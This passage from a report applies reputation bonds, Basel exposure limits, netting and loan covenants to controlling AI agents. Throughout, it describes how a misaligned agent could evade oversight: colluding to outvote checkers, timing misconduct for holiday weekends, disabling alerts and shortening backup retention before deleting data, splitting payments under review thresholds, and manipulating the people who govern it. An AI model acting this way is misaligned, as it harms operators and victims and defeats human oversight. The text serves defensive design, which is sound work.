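These results depend on the agent expecting future payoffs. The model has no final period, but an operator may replace an agent within months. An agent that expects to be replaced would behave as if β were low, however often customers arrived. Becker and Stigler's official is similarly tempted to misbehave near retirement, which is why the bond has to stay in place until then. Applying this reasoning to agents awaiting replacement is an inference.

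A larger stake can also increase the temptation to defect. A defecting agent loses each unit of stake once, while an honest agent pays a cost of *a* per unit in every period, for a total of *a*/(1 − β). If *a* exceeds 1 − β, keeping the stake costs more than losing it, so raising the stake makes defection relatively more attractive to an agent with enough volume. When reputation changes slowly, this never turns an honest agent into a defector as long as honest work stays profitable, which the model assumes. If the fee were 2% and the agent had to lock up half its volume at a cost of 5%, the stake would cost 2.5% of volume and honest work would lose money. *Tempting the Agent* leaves that case for later research.

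The formulas hold only when each transaction changes the agent's reputation very little. The researchers tested them by solving the full model numerically, with agents that could take 70% of the volume and earned a 6% fee. When new ratings had a weight of 0.001 in the agent's reputation, the numerical solutions matched the formulas. Temptation rose with reputation when there was no stake, and a large enough stake eliminated defection. As the weight increased to 0.2, this pattern no longer held, and temptation could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another. A market where a few bad reviews can ruin an agent may therefore behave quite differently from the one the formulas describe.

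Even if an agent would never defect, a higher stake makes additional business less profitable, so the agent spends less on the quality that would attract that business. The best stake in the model is therefore the smallest one that prevents defection.

The model is theoretical, with illustrative parameters, and nobody has yet fitted it to the behaviour of real agents. It does prove that we can't assume a good reputation makes an agent safer, even if the agent is entirely rational and cares only about money.

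### Agents that discard their names

The cost of restarting, κR, depends on how easily an agent can get a new identity. If restarting cost nothing in the example, the stake needed to deter defection would rise from 0.357 to 0.46, and an agent with a smaller stake would gain by defecting at any volume. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the same problem among people online in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If anyone can return under a new name, users have reason to distrust every newcomer, so honest newcomers must accept poor treatment until they build a record.

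Forcing an agent that cheats to start over under a new name can still punish it more than letting it keep the old one. If it keeps its name, its score falls but it retains its long record; if it starts over, it loses both. In *Tempting the Agent*, forcing a restart generally leaves fewer situations in which an agent gains by defecting. The punishment works only if customers find out about the misconduct and give newcomers little business. It also does not affect a person who already runs ten other agents under different names. The Ethereum registry standard ERC-8004, for example, gives an agent a lasting identifier without tying it to a legally responsible person.

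*AgentCity*, a design for an economy of agents with many different owners, addresses both problems. It ties every agent to a human owner and requires a registration stake of 1,000 units by default. Flooding the system with 50 fake agents would require locking up 50,000 units. But the owner gets the stake back when an agent leaves with no work outstanding. If the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, keeping 50 fake agents for a month would cost only about 208 units unless someone caught them, so the stake works better as a penalty after detection than as an entry fee.

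### Stakes and the chance of detection

*Tempting the Agent* assumes that an agent always forfeits its stake after defecting. If it forfeited the stake only half the time, the necessary stake in the one-period example would rise from 0.357 to about 0.73 of the volume, which is more than the agent could steal. The stake would have to be even larger if undetected agents avoided the cost of restarting, which this calculation assumes they still bear.

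The deterrence rule in *AgentCity* includes detection explicitly:

chance of detection × stake × share forfeited > profit from defecting.

If an agent could gain 10,000 units from misconduct and would forfeit its whole stake if caught, the stake needed to deter it must exceed 10,000 units when detection is certain, 20,000 when the chance of detection is 50%, and about 30,300 when it is 33%. If there is no chance of detection, no stake is large enough.

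The chance of catching misconduct depends on the type of misconduct and on how the work is checked. *AgentCity* can compare a digital fingerprint of the output, have several agents repeat the task, or ask a person to review it. It assumes that all three checks almost always catch an agent that submits a different output from the one required. If the output has the right format but a subtly wrong meaning, the assumed detection rate is zero for the fingerprint check, 33% to 67% for repetition, and 70% to 90% for human review. Even a human reviewer is assumed to catch only 20% to 40% of cases in which an agent wastes computing resources. These rates are assumptions made for a security analysis, so any stake calculated from them is only as reliable as they are.

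Collusion can make the stake useless. Suppose three agents perform the same task, two of them must agree, and each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a manipulation. If one agent cheats, the chance that at least one of the others notices is 75%. If two cheat, they outvote the third, and their chance of being caught falls to zero. The 75% figure is correct only if the two honest agents notice independently, and two copies of the same model could easily miss the same manipulation.

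Some penalties in *AgentCity* are fixed sums. By default, an agent forfeits 50 units for missing a deadline, 100 for a task that fails after an emergency freeze and 500 for running code that doesn't match the registered version. If the agent's fault stops the whole project, it forfeits its entire stake for the task. A fine of 500 might deter an agent that could gain 400 by swapping its code, but not one that could gain 50,000. Fixed fines are weakest when the agent has the most to gain, which is when strategically timed failure is most likely.

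Victims may not receive the forfeited money either. The contract code in *AgentCity* sends half to a common treasury and half to an insurance pool. Forfeited stakes also help pay for governance rewards. If those rewards went to the people who judge misconduct, the judges would profit from convictions, much like Becker and Stigler's employer.

### A bond that limits liability

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, instead use a bond to persuade an operator to accept outside control. In their scheme, the people whom an agent affects contribute money either to let it run or to stop it, and the agent itself has no money or vote. The scheme gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. For example, five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while a single opponent who gives 36 counts for 36. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the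 agent receives a computing budget for a fixed period, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately.

Before each period, the operator places a bond in escrow. The operator forfeits the bond if the agent runs, someone proves that the agent caused harm, and the finding stands after a challenge window and an appeal. The money goes to people who had contributed to stop the agent and whom it then harmed. People who supported the agent or took no part have no claim on the bond, even if the agent harms them.

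In return, the operator's liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, and is uncapped otherwise. This gives the operator a reason to join the scheme and follow its rules, but the cap can recreate Shavell's problem, a connection Chandra and colleagues do not draw. With a bond of $1 million and a possible harm of $5 million, even a rich operator would choose precautions as if it had only $1 million to lose. Even when liability is uncapped, victims can't collect more than the operator owns.

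The bond may also increase the agent's authority. People partly judge an agent by the size of its bond, since an operator that expects trouble would be reluctant to post a large one. A larger bond can therefore attract more support, which releases more computing power, up to the safety ceiling. If the bond doesn't grow as fast as the harm the agent could do, victims may be less well protected. An agent can also win support by behaving well for a while or by persuading voters directly. Chandra and colleagues call an agent's ability to manipulate the people who govern it their central open problem.

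Finally, an auditor or a court has to decide whether harm occurred, because computer chips can certify only which model ran and how much computing power it used. Chandra and colleagues therefore restrict the scheme to agents whose results people can check, such as one that allocates electricity on a grid. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which they would rely on the safety ceiling.

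### An agent that does not value money

The deterrence calculation in *Tempting the Agent* subtracts the deposit from the agent's own payoff. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that losing money may have no effect on an AI system. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will pursue whatever goal their designers gave them. Nor do they necessarily care about prison or public disgrace. Developers might be able to build agents that care about their own wealth, but Kolt warns that this could make matters worse. He cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that an agent with its own resources to protect has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else.

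Kolt also argues that many agents fail because they lack competence rather than motivation. If a customer-service agent misstates a refund policy because it has never seen a similar case, posting a deposit won't make it more accurate.

One reply is that the operator should post the deposit. *AgentCity* and Chandra et al. both take this approach, since the people who run agents do value money. An operator's deposit helps prevent accidents about as well as a firm's deposit does. An operator with $1 million at risk has a reason to test the agent, watch it and limit what it can do, at least if the operator can afford to lose the money and regards the money as its own.

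The reply is much weaker if the agent's aims differ from its operator's. In the one-period example, suppose the agent values what it can take but is indifferent to its operator's deposit. It then gains by defecting at any volume above 0.22, whatever the stake. An operator who posted a stake of 0.3 and relied on the model would consider the agent safe up to 0.64, and might entrust it with almost three times as much as is safe. An agent that wanted to hurt its operator would count the forfeiture as a benefit.

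The operator could try to train the agent to avoid forfeitures. But the deposit is forfeited only when someone proves misconduct, so the training would also reward the agent for hiding it. The deposit can still compensate victims and give the operator a reason to be careful. For example, an operator who can't tell whether an agent is misaligned may give it less authority. The protection then comes from the reduced authority, because the deposit has no direct effect on the agent. These conclusions are inferences from the models.

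Another reply is to give the agent a fund of its own. In Roman law, the head of a household could let a child or an enslaved person trade with a separate fund called a peculium, which the head of the household still legally owned. Creditors could sue him, but normally only up to the value of the fund. If he had ordered the deal himself, he owed the full amount. Ugo Pagallo discusses a digital version for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). An operator could register an agent together with its fund, so that anyone could check the fund's value before dealing with the agent.

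A registered fund can compensate victims even if the agent is indifferent to money, as long as neither the agent nor the operator can empty it first. It has the same limit as in Shavell's example, because a $100,000 fund covers only a tenth of a $1 million loss.

The fund can deter a misaligned agent only if the agent wants the money. It might, even if it doesn't value money for its own sake, because money can buy computing power or people's help. But if the agent controls the fund, it can spend everything on its own aims and leave nothing for the victims. If someone else keeps the fund locked, the victims are better protected, but the agent has little reason to care about losing the money unless it expects to receive it later. Even then, the fund would deter the agent only until a single act of misconduct was worth more to it than the money. The operator could raise that threshold by promising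 a larger fund, but would eventually have to hand the money to an agent whose aims it does not share.

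## Concentration limits, netting and caps on irreversible actions

A cap limits the loss from one agent's failure, but separate caps on ten agents may achieve little if a single fault can make all ten fail together. Banks have the same problem with borrowers that look separate, and use detailed rules to decide which borrowers to count as one.

### How a bank decides what counts as one exposure

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* caps a bank's total exposure to one counterparty, or to a group of connected counterparties, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is the bank's main cushion against losses and consists largely of shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with $1 billion of Tier 1 capital can have at most $250 million at risk with one counterparty or connected group. If both sides are among the largest global banks, the limit is 15%, or $150 million in this example.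 A bank that exceeds the limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

A bank's other capital rules assume that it lends to a vast number of small borrowers, so no single default matters much. The large-exposure limit protects the bank when that assumption is wrong. The Basel Committee cites Johnson Matthey Bankers, a British bank that failed in 1984 because of concentrated exposures. Governments are exempt from the limit, but an ordinary company can't earn a higher one with a good credit record.

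Two counterparties are connected if one controls the other or if they are economically dependent, meaning that financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. A bank must assume control if one company holds more than half of the other's voting rights, and it must also check whether one can appoint the other's directors or steer its management. Companies may be economically dependent if, for example, a supplier gets half its income from one customer, or two firms rely on the same lender and have no replacement. BIS's *Supervisory framework for measuring and controlling large exposures* describes connected counterparties as "interdependent and likely to fail simultaneously".

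A bank can treat economically dependent firms as separate if it shows its supervisor that one could survive the other's default by finding new customers or funding in time. It must check for such dependence whenever its exposure to a single counterparty exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital.

The Basel Committee also deals with links that a bank can't see. If a bank can't identify the assets of a fund it invests in, it must add the investment, unless it is very small, to its other unidentified holdings and treat the total as a loan to a single "unknown client", subject to the same 25% limit. The bank therefore has nothing to gain from leaving holdings unidentified. Several funds with the same manager may also count as one exposure, because fraud by the manager could damage all of them.

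### Ten agents that run on one model

Suppose an operator runs ten agents, each with a cap of $20,000. Applying the Basel tests to them is a fairly straightforward inference. The agents meet the control test if one of them directs the rest, or if a single credential gives access to all ten accounts. They meet the dependence test if they run on the same model and can fail for the same reason. In either case, the operator has one exposure of $200,000.

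If each of ten agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and losing its $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000 whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing $60,000 or more is about 1 in 9,000, but if the agents always fail together, there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $200,000.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated a fleet of 256 agents and calculated the reserve each agent would need to cover recoverable financial losses with 99% confidence. An agent on its own needed $2,245. In a fleet of independent agents, each needed $153, because large losses rarely coincided. When the agents shared a model, each needed $782, or about $200,000 for the fleet instead of $39,000. The reserve per agent was still 65% lower than for a single agent, so their claim that adding agents on one model does not spread the risk is too strong. The size of the drop depends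 on the correlation they assumed between agents' failures, which they did not estimate from real agents.

A large fleet of agents running on one model may also attract attackers. Suppose it costs $150,000 to find a way of hijacking the model. If the model runs five agents with $20,000 each, an attacker could take at most $100,000 and would lose money. With ten agents, the attacker could take $200,000 and make a profit. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result for attacks whose cost doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. They call for limits on shared models, which the result supports, and for a charge that rises with concentration. Grouping agents by developer or shared credential would extend their proposal and is this report's inference.

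Someone also has to be able to apply such a limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that when many firms build services on the same few models, no single firm can see the shared dependence or fix it alone. An operator knows which model its own agents use, but often not which model its suppliers' agents use. The "unknown client" rule suggests the cautious approach of putting all agents with undisclosed models into one group with one limit.

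*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about correlated failure. It notes that providers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. This resembles the Basel exception for firms that can find another lender. However, a backup helps most when a model goes offline. If the model stays online and sends money to the wrong people, switching providers doesn't recover the money.

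Using different models also leaves some common causes of failure in place. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists poisoned training data that reaches many developers, jailbreaks that work on every model, and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents trained on overlapping data may settle on similar strategies without collaborating. Nagaraj and Lee find that agents that share no model can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. An operator should therefore ask whose output each agent relies on, as well as which model it runs.

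Insurance can concentrate a customer's exposure in the insurer. Under the Basel rules, a bank that buys a guarantee on a loan must count the guaranteed amount as an exposure to the guarantor. Similarly, a customer who deals with ten agents covered by the same insurer may have a single large exposure to that insurer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who holds that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many clients at once.

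### Close-out netting and the law

The size of an exposure also depends on close-out netting. Suppose a firm fails with two contracts outstanding with a bank, worth 80 and −50 to the bank, and the firm's creditors recover 40% of their claims. With netting, the bank has a single claim of 30, so it receives 12 and loses 18.

Without netting, the bank pays the 50 it owes and recovers only 32 of the 80 it is owed, so it loses 48. Netting saves the bank 30, mostly at the expense of the failed firm's other creditors, who would otherwise have shared the bank's payment of 50.

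Those creditors have a reason to challenge the netting agreement, so its value depends on whether a court will uphold it after the firm has failed. If the court rejects it, the person winding up the firm can demand payment on the contract that favours the firm and leave the bank to claim on the other alongside the firm's other creditors. The Basel Committee therefore allows a bank to net loans against deposits for the large-exposure limit only if the netting agreement is legally enforceable. It also forbids netting between a bank's trading positions and its ordinary lending.

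### When a clearing house increases exposure

Netting works only among contracts that the parties can settle together. Duffie and Zhu (2011) showed in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* that a new clearing house can increase average exposure by separating contracts that used to offset each other.

A draft by Duffie and Zhu (2009) gives a simple example. Dealer A is exposed to Dealer B for $100 million on credit default swaps, and B is exposed to A for $150 million on interest-rate swaps. If they net everything, the largest possible loss between them is $50 million, which B would bear. If a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, nothing offsets B's $150 million claim on A, and the largest possible loss between the two dealers triples.

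A clearing house can also reduce exposure. If dealer B owes dealer A $100 million, C owes B the same amount and A owes C the same amount, no pair of dealers can net anything. A clearing house that stands between all three can cancel all three debts.

To compare the two effects, Duffie and Zhu consider N dealers who trade K classes of derivatives. They assume that the exposures are independent, follow a bell curve and are equally variable in every class and for every pair of dealers. Before clearing, a dealer nets all K classes with each of the other N − 1 dealers, and its total expected exposure is proportional to

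(N − 1) × √K.

If a clearing house takes over one class, the dealer nets the remaining K − 1 classes with each dealer separately and nets the cleared class across all of them. Its total is then proportional to

(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

The second total is smaller only if

K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

The clearing house reduces average exposure only if at least seven dealers take part when there are two classes, or at least fifteen when there are four. With four classes, clearing one of them raises average exposure by about 3% if there are ten dealers and lowers it by about 2% if there are twenty. In this model, a clearing house that handles all the classes always reduces average exposure, and splitting the classes among several clearing houses is always worse than using one.

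The condition concerns average exposure before collateral. It leaves out the chance that one dealer's default causes others, as Duffie and Zhu acknowledge, and it also leaves out concentration. With ten dealers and five classes, each dealer's expected exposure to the clearing house is 34% larger than its exposure to any single dealer was before clearing. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the analysis to other patterns of trading and finds cases in which clearing raises the average exposure but makes it less variable. A firm that fears an extreme loss more than a slightly higher average might still prefer clearing in those cases.

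An escrow service for agents could have the same effect, though this is an inference. Suppose one company, through its agent, owes another $80,000 for computing time and is owed $50,000 for data. If the service requires escrow only for computing time, the first company must lock up the full $80,000 and still wait for its $50,000. If it covered both, the company could net the two debts and lock up only $30,000.

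### What agents can and cannot offset

Payments between the same two companies can offset each other, even if different agents arranged them. If a company owes a supplier $8,000 for one agent's order and the supplier owes it a $5,000 refund on another agent's order, the company can pay the $3,000 difference. The companies are the legal parties, so they need an agreement that covers all their agents' contracts.

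Other kinds of harm can't be offset. If an agent leaks a customer database in March and wins a $5,000 refund in April, the refund doesn't make the data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a breach of the law. If the operator pays compensation for the leak, that adds to its costs and doesn't undo the disclosure.

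Going further and netting an agent's permissions would be dangerous, though this too is an inference from finance. Two debts between the same parties can cancel because, if one party defaults, the other can settle them together. An agent's permissions to buy and to sell don't offset each other in this way, because the agent chooses when and how to use each.

Suppose an operator lets a trading agent buy and sell as long as its net position stays below $12,000. The agent buys 1,000 shares from an accomplice for $11 each and sells them back for $9. Its net position returns to zero, and the operator has lost $2,000. After fifty rounds the operator has lost $100,000, although the agent never held more than $11,000 of shares. If the operator had also limited total purchases to $50,000, the agent could have completed only four rounds, losing $8,000.

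### Gross limits against net limits

A gross limit caps what a counterparty owes before subtracting what it is owed or the collateral it has pledged. Better Markets (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked the Basel Committee in a public letter to develop binding gross limits. It argues mainly that netting and collateral tend to fail in the crises for which banks need them.

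The letter's best example is Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in 2008. On the day before the bankruptcy, Lehman's largest counterparties met to reduce their exposures to one another by netting. The effort largely failed. Little trading took place, and in stressed markets the firms found it hard to agree on what the contracts were worth. Settling Lehman's own derivatives took years. A bank that expects to net 80 against 50 may therefore have to survive for a long time without knowing whether its claim is 30, 10 or 45.

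Better Markets also doubts that banks will adopt gross limits voluntarily. The Basel Committee's current guidance lists gross measures only as an option for banks' internal limits. A group of twelve large banks admitted in 1999 that it is hard for a few firms to hold back while competitors profit from a booming market.

The argument against gross limits is that gross exposure can be a poor measure of what a bank would lose. Duffie and Zhu cite figures for June 2008 in which netting between pairs of firms reduced gross derivatives exposures from $20.4 trillion to $3.9 trillion, though the comparison is rough because the net figure excludes credit default swaps. A limit tight enough to restrain gross exposure could block much trading that carries little credit risk. It could also discourage hedging. A bank that offsets a risky contract with an opposite one with the same counterparty has less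 to lose, but its gross exposure may grow. If the bank signed the second contract with someone else to stay under the limit, it would lose the benefit of netting the two.

Lehman's failure shows that netting can be slow and disputed. That is a good reason to back a net limit with a looser gross limit, but a weaker reason to ignore enforceable netting altogether.

The argument for gross limits is much stronger for an agent that may be misaligned. Where the law upholds netting, a failed firm can't choose to perform only the contracts that hurt its bank, but an agent can use whichever of its permissions do the most damage and leave the rest unused. Its operator should therefore add up the permissions, and use net figures only for debts that a court would let the operator set off.

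### Caps on irreversible actions

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from deleting records or publishing a secret. To cap irreversible actions, an operator first has to decide which actions are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee judge severity by whether someone will detect the harm in time to repair it, and the same test works here. A deletion that the operator can reverse for seven days is irreversible in practice if nobody checks for a month.

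The examples below apply that test. The limits in the last column are inferences.

| Action | How long the operator can undo it | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving files to a recycle bin | Until someone empties the bin | Checks more frequent than the emptying |
| Sending a payment | Until the payment becomes final | A cap on value, and a delay before release |
| Emailing customers | Not at all, though a correction may help | A cap on the number of recipients |
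| Sending customer records to an outsider | Not at all | A block, or approval by a person each time |
| Deleting the only backup | Not at all | A block |

An operator can't classify every action in advance. The "unknown client" rule again suggests treating all unclassified actions as irreversible and counting them together against one small cap. The agent can then still try unfamiliar tasks, but it can't avoid the cap by finding an action that nobody listed.

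A cap can limit the number of actions or their total value. A limit of ten payments a day would allow ten payments of $20,000, while a limit of $50,000 a day would allow 50,000 payments of $1, which could overwhelm the people who check them. Using both limits is safer. For actions without a market price, the operator can count the records, accounts or people affected.

How much an agent can spend also depends on when its cap resets. If a $50,000 cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $50,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $50,000 two minutes later. A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 24 hours, prevents this, but it still refills when nobody is checking. The operator could instead let the cap refill only after a person has reviewed the earlier actions. Losses from unreviewed actions then can't exceed $50,000, however late the review is. However, legitimate work stops whenever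 the reviewers fall behind, so the operator has to pay for enough of them.

Banks exempt exposures to one another that begin and end within the same day, to avoid disrupting payments. An operator shouldn't copy this exemption, because a fast agent can do all its damage within minutes.

Limits expressed as a rate can also permit a great deal of harm. Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents that could make irreversible transfers of about $80,000. With human review alone, the chance of such a transfer getting through never fell below about 0.066% per session, or about 660 transfers a year at a million sessions. Even a limit of one per thousand sessions would allow 1,000 transfers a year at that volume.

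The proof that some irreversible actions must be made impossible starts with an operator that will accept an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions. A harmful transfer of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.59% of all sessions, so it can account for 59% of the worst 1%. The average loss in those worst sessions is therefore at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500, and neither review nor recovery reduces it.

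The proof assumes that reviewers can't stop the transfer, so its conclusion about review follows almost directly. In the simulation, however, reviewers stopped some transfers, and losses fell as review increased. The argument applies best to actions that take effect before anyone can look at them. A hard cap suits these actions because a limit of $2,500 per session makes a $50,000 transfer impossible while still allowing small ones. Nagaraj and Lee also suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate system that has its own authorisation and isn't run by an agent.

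Another option is a holding period, which helps only if someone reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. For example, the agent orders a payment, but the bank or escrow service doesn't release it for 24 hours. Suppose the operator notices 60% of bad payments within that time and can cancel 95% of those it notices. The operator then stops 57% of bad payments, and the expected loss on a bad payment of $20,000 falls to $8,600. If the operator notices 90%, the expected loss falls to $2,900.

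An agent that can choose its timing will look for periods when few people are watching, such as the start of a holiday weekend. It might also hide one bad payment order among 5,000 harmless ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review became less effective when many actions needed attention at once. The operator can count only staffed hours towards the holding period and cap the number of orders in the queue. The agent must also be unable to approve its own orders or shorten the delay.

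The hardest problem is that an agent can cause irreversible harm through a series of reversible steps. Suppose a company keeps deleted files for 30 days. An agent shortens that period to one day, switches off an alert, and then moves the customer database to the recycle bin. The company could have easily undone each step when the agent took it, but two days later the database is gone.

The operator can partly solve this by treating anything that weakens recovery as irreversible, including changes to backups, logs, alerts and permissions. The operator can also test whether recovery works instead of checking each step, for example by restoring the previous day's data on a separate machine each day. If the restoration fails, the agent loses its authority until someone finds out why.

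Splitting a large payment into smaller ones is a simpler version of the same problem. If a person reviews only payments above $1,000, an agent can send 200 payments of $990 and move $198,000 without review. The Basel Committee's rules require banks to be able to show that they haven't avoided the large-exposure limit by making many small investments in the same assets. An operator can similarly add up payments by recipient, and combine the payments of all agents that share a model or credential.

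Adding up exposure across agents works only if the operator knows what to count. Ten agents could each give an outsider one harmless fact about a company's security, and the outsider could combine them into a plan for breaking in. No single message would exceed a limit, and the number of messages would look normal.

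## Statistical studies of loan covenants, and staged permissions for agents

Unlike a fixed cap, a loan covenant responds to changes in the borrower's condition. Economists have followed thousands of borrowers before and after a covenant breach, so the evidence on covenants is stronger than that on most controls an operator might copy for AI agents.

### What happens when a borrower breaches a covenant

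Loan agreements contain affirmative covenants, which require the borrower to do things such as pay its taxes, and negative covenants, which forbid things such as selling major assets. They also contain financial covenants, which set limits on accounting figures. For example, a firm might have to keep its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts) above 1.5. In most bank loans the borrower must pass such a test every quarter, which makes it a maintenance covenant. Bonds more often carry incurrence covenants, which apply only when the borrower takes a particular step, such as issuing new debt.

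If the ratio falls to 1.4, the borrower is in default even if it has paid everything on time. The lender can demand the whole loan back, cancel any unused credit and seize collateral. Lenders rarely go that far and usually waive the breach, often in return for new terms. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) describes a typical case from 2005, when Digital Generation Systems breached a limit on its debt. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the capital spending they allowed. They also began checking that spending every quarter instead of every year. The company had strong cash flows the following year.

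Clifford Smith and Jerold Warner explained covenants in *On Financial Contracting* (1979) as a way to reduce conflicts between lenders and shareholders. Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets owes $80 million and can take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with $150 million or $30 million. The gamble loses $10 million on average, but it raises the shareholders' expected share from $20 million to $35 million and lowers the lenders' from $80 million to $55 million, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

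No contract can list every such gamble in advance. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton proposed that the contract should instead settle who decides. In their model, an owner-manager gets both cash and private benefits from a project, such as the prestige of running a larger firm. The manager keeps control unless an agreed signal suggests that the private benefits will lead the manager to a bad decision, in which case control passes to the lender. The signal is imperfect, so control sometimes passes when the manager would have chosen well. Roberts and Sufi add in *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (2009) that real lenders gain only limited rights after a breach, not the power to run the firm.

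Roberts and Sufi also compared how often listed American firms reported a breach with how often firms of the same credit rating missed a payment.

| Chance within a year | Rated A or higher | BBB | BB | B | CCC or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a covenant | 1.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 18.4% |
| Missed payment | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 7.2% | 21.9% |

A firm rated BB is more than seven times as likely to breach a covenant as to miss a payment, so its lender can often act early. For the weakest firms, a payment default is more likely than a reported breach, although some of them had already missed a payment.

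### What lenders do with the control they gain

Firms that breach covenants are usually in trouble already and might have cut their spending anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, dealt with this problem using a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a firm with $1.05 billion should differ little from one with $0.95 billion, except that the second firm's lender has gained control.

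Chava and Roberts studied American non-financial firms from 1994 to 2005 whose loans had covenants on net worth or the current ratio. On simple averages, firms in breach invested 26% less under current-ratio covenants and 39% less under net-worth covenants. After controlling for cash flow, investment opportunities and each firm's usual spending, they found that investment fell by about 1% of the firm's capital per quarter, or 13% of its earlier level. The simple averages would therefore overstate the effect by a factor of two or three. For firms within 20% of the covenant threshold, the estimated fall was between 0.7% and 1% of capital per quarter.

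The fall was 1.7% of capital when the firm had never borrowed from the lender before and 0.2% when the two had a long relationship. It was also much larger for firms with a single lender than for those with a large group of lenders. Lenders seem to intervene most when they know the borrower least and can act without consulting others.

Roberts and Sufi searched the official filings of listed companies from 1996 to 2005 and found that more than a quarter reported breaching a loan covenant at some point. In the quarter after a breach, new borrowing net of repayments fell by about 0.7% of the firm's assets. In a random sample of the firms that reported a breach, one in three said that the lender had reduced its credit, raised its interest rate or demanded more collateral, yet only 4% left their lenders within two quarters. The fall in borrowing was larger among firms without a credit rating,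 which find it harder to borrow elsewhere, so a lender's power after a breach depends partly on the borrower lacking better alternatives.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), a study of corporate governance, found that between 10% and 20% of firms report breaching a loan covenant in any year. After a breach, acquisitions and payments to shareholders fall, and more chief executives leave. In the study's 2009 draft, the chance that a firm forced out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% per quarter before a breach to nearly 4% in the quarter after it. Operating cash flow, which had been falling for more than a year, rose by 5% of assets at an annual rate over the next three quarters.

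Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' actions raise the value of the average firm that breaches a covenant. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* cites earlier research that found breaches costly to shareholders. The case that lenders improve performance is weaker than the case that they reduce investment, because a firm may recover from several bad quarters without help. Nini and colleagues tested and rejected this explanation. Chava and Roberts warn against treating the fall in investment as either good or bad for the firm, since a lender can stop a sound project as well as a reckless one.

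### What the comparisons leave out

The discontinuity design estimates what happens when a lender gains control over a firm close to its covenant threshold. It provides little evidence about firms far below the threshold, or about what borrowers would have done without covenants. It also misses deterrence, because a firm whose manager turns down a risky project for fear of a breach looks like any other firm that passed its test.

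The design also assumes that firms can't place themselves just above the threshold, but some apparently try. In *Debt Covenant Violation and Manipulation of Accruals* (1994), Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo examined 94 firms that reported breaches. In the year before the breach, these firms' profits included unusually large accruals, amounts booked but not yet received or paid in cash. Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner found in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002) that unusually few borrowers were just below their thresholds and unusually many were at or just above them.

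If firms that narrowly pass a covenant test include many that adjusted their accounts, they are a poor comparison for firms that narrowly fail. Chava and Roberts therefore added two measures of abnormal accruals to their analysis, and the estimated fall in investment barely changed. They also got similar results from firms far from the threshold, which had little reason to adjust their accounts. Measures of abnormal accruals are noisy, but manipulation probably doesn't explain the main result.

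Breaches are also hard to identify. Chava and Roberts inferred them by comparing firms' accounts with the thresholds in a loan database, but lenders sometimes change thresholds later. *CovenantAI* (Steffen, Saunders and Verhoff, 2025) presents a dataset that separates amendments, waivers and breaches more accurately than keyword searches or that database. Researchers could use it to check how many of the inferred breaches were real.

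### Fewer covenants and fewer false alarms

*Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) found that the share of listed American firms reporting a covenant breach fell by about 70% between 1997 and 2019. Loans in 2019 had roughly half as many financial covenants as loans in 1997, and the remaining covenants were looser.

Griffin and colleagues treated covenants like medical tests to find out what lenders lost. They counted a breach as a true alarm if the lender then made a significant change to the loan, and as a false alarm if the lender only granted a waiver. A missed case was a firm that went bankrupt within a year without breaching a covenant. More than half of all breaches were false alarms. The share of healthy firms that set off a false alarm fell from over 5% a year in the late 1990s to under 0.5% by 2019, which explains 61% of the decline in breaches. A drop in the number of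 distressed firms explains another 25%. The rest of the decline came from covenants missing more distressed firms. Covenants caught over 70% of these firms for most of the period, but only about half after the financial crisis.

When a firm went bankrupt without first breaching a covenant, lenders recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of what it owed than when a breach came first. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the firms. The method also probably undercounts these missed cases, because it treats a distressed firm as healthy if it neither breaches a covenant nor goes bankrupt within the year. Still, the figures support Griffin and colleagues' main conclusion that the warnings lenders gave up were mostly false alarms.

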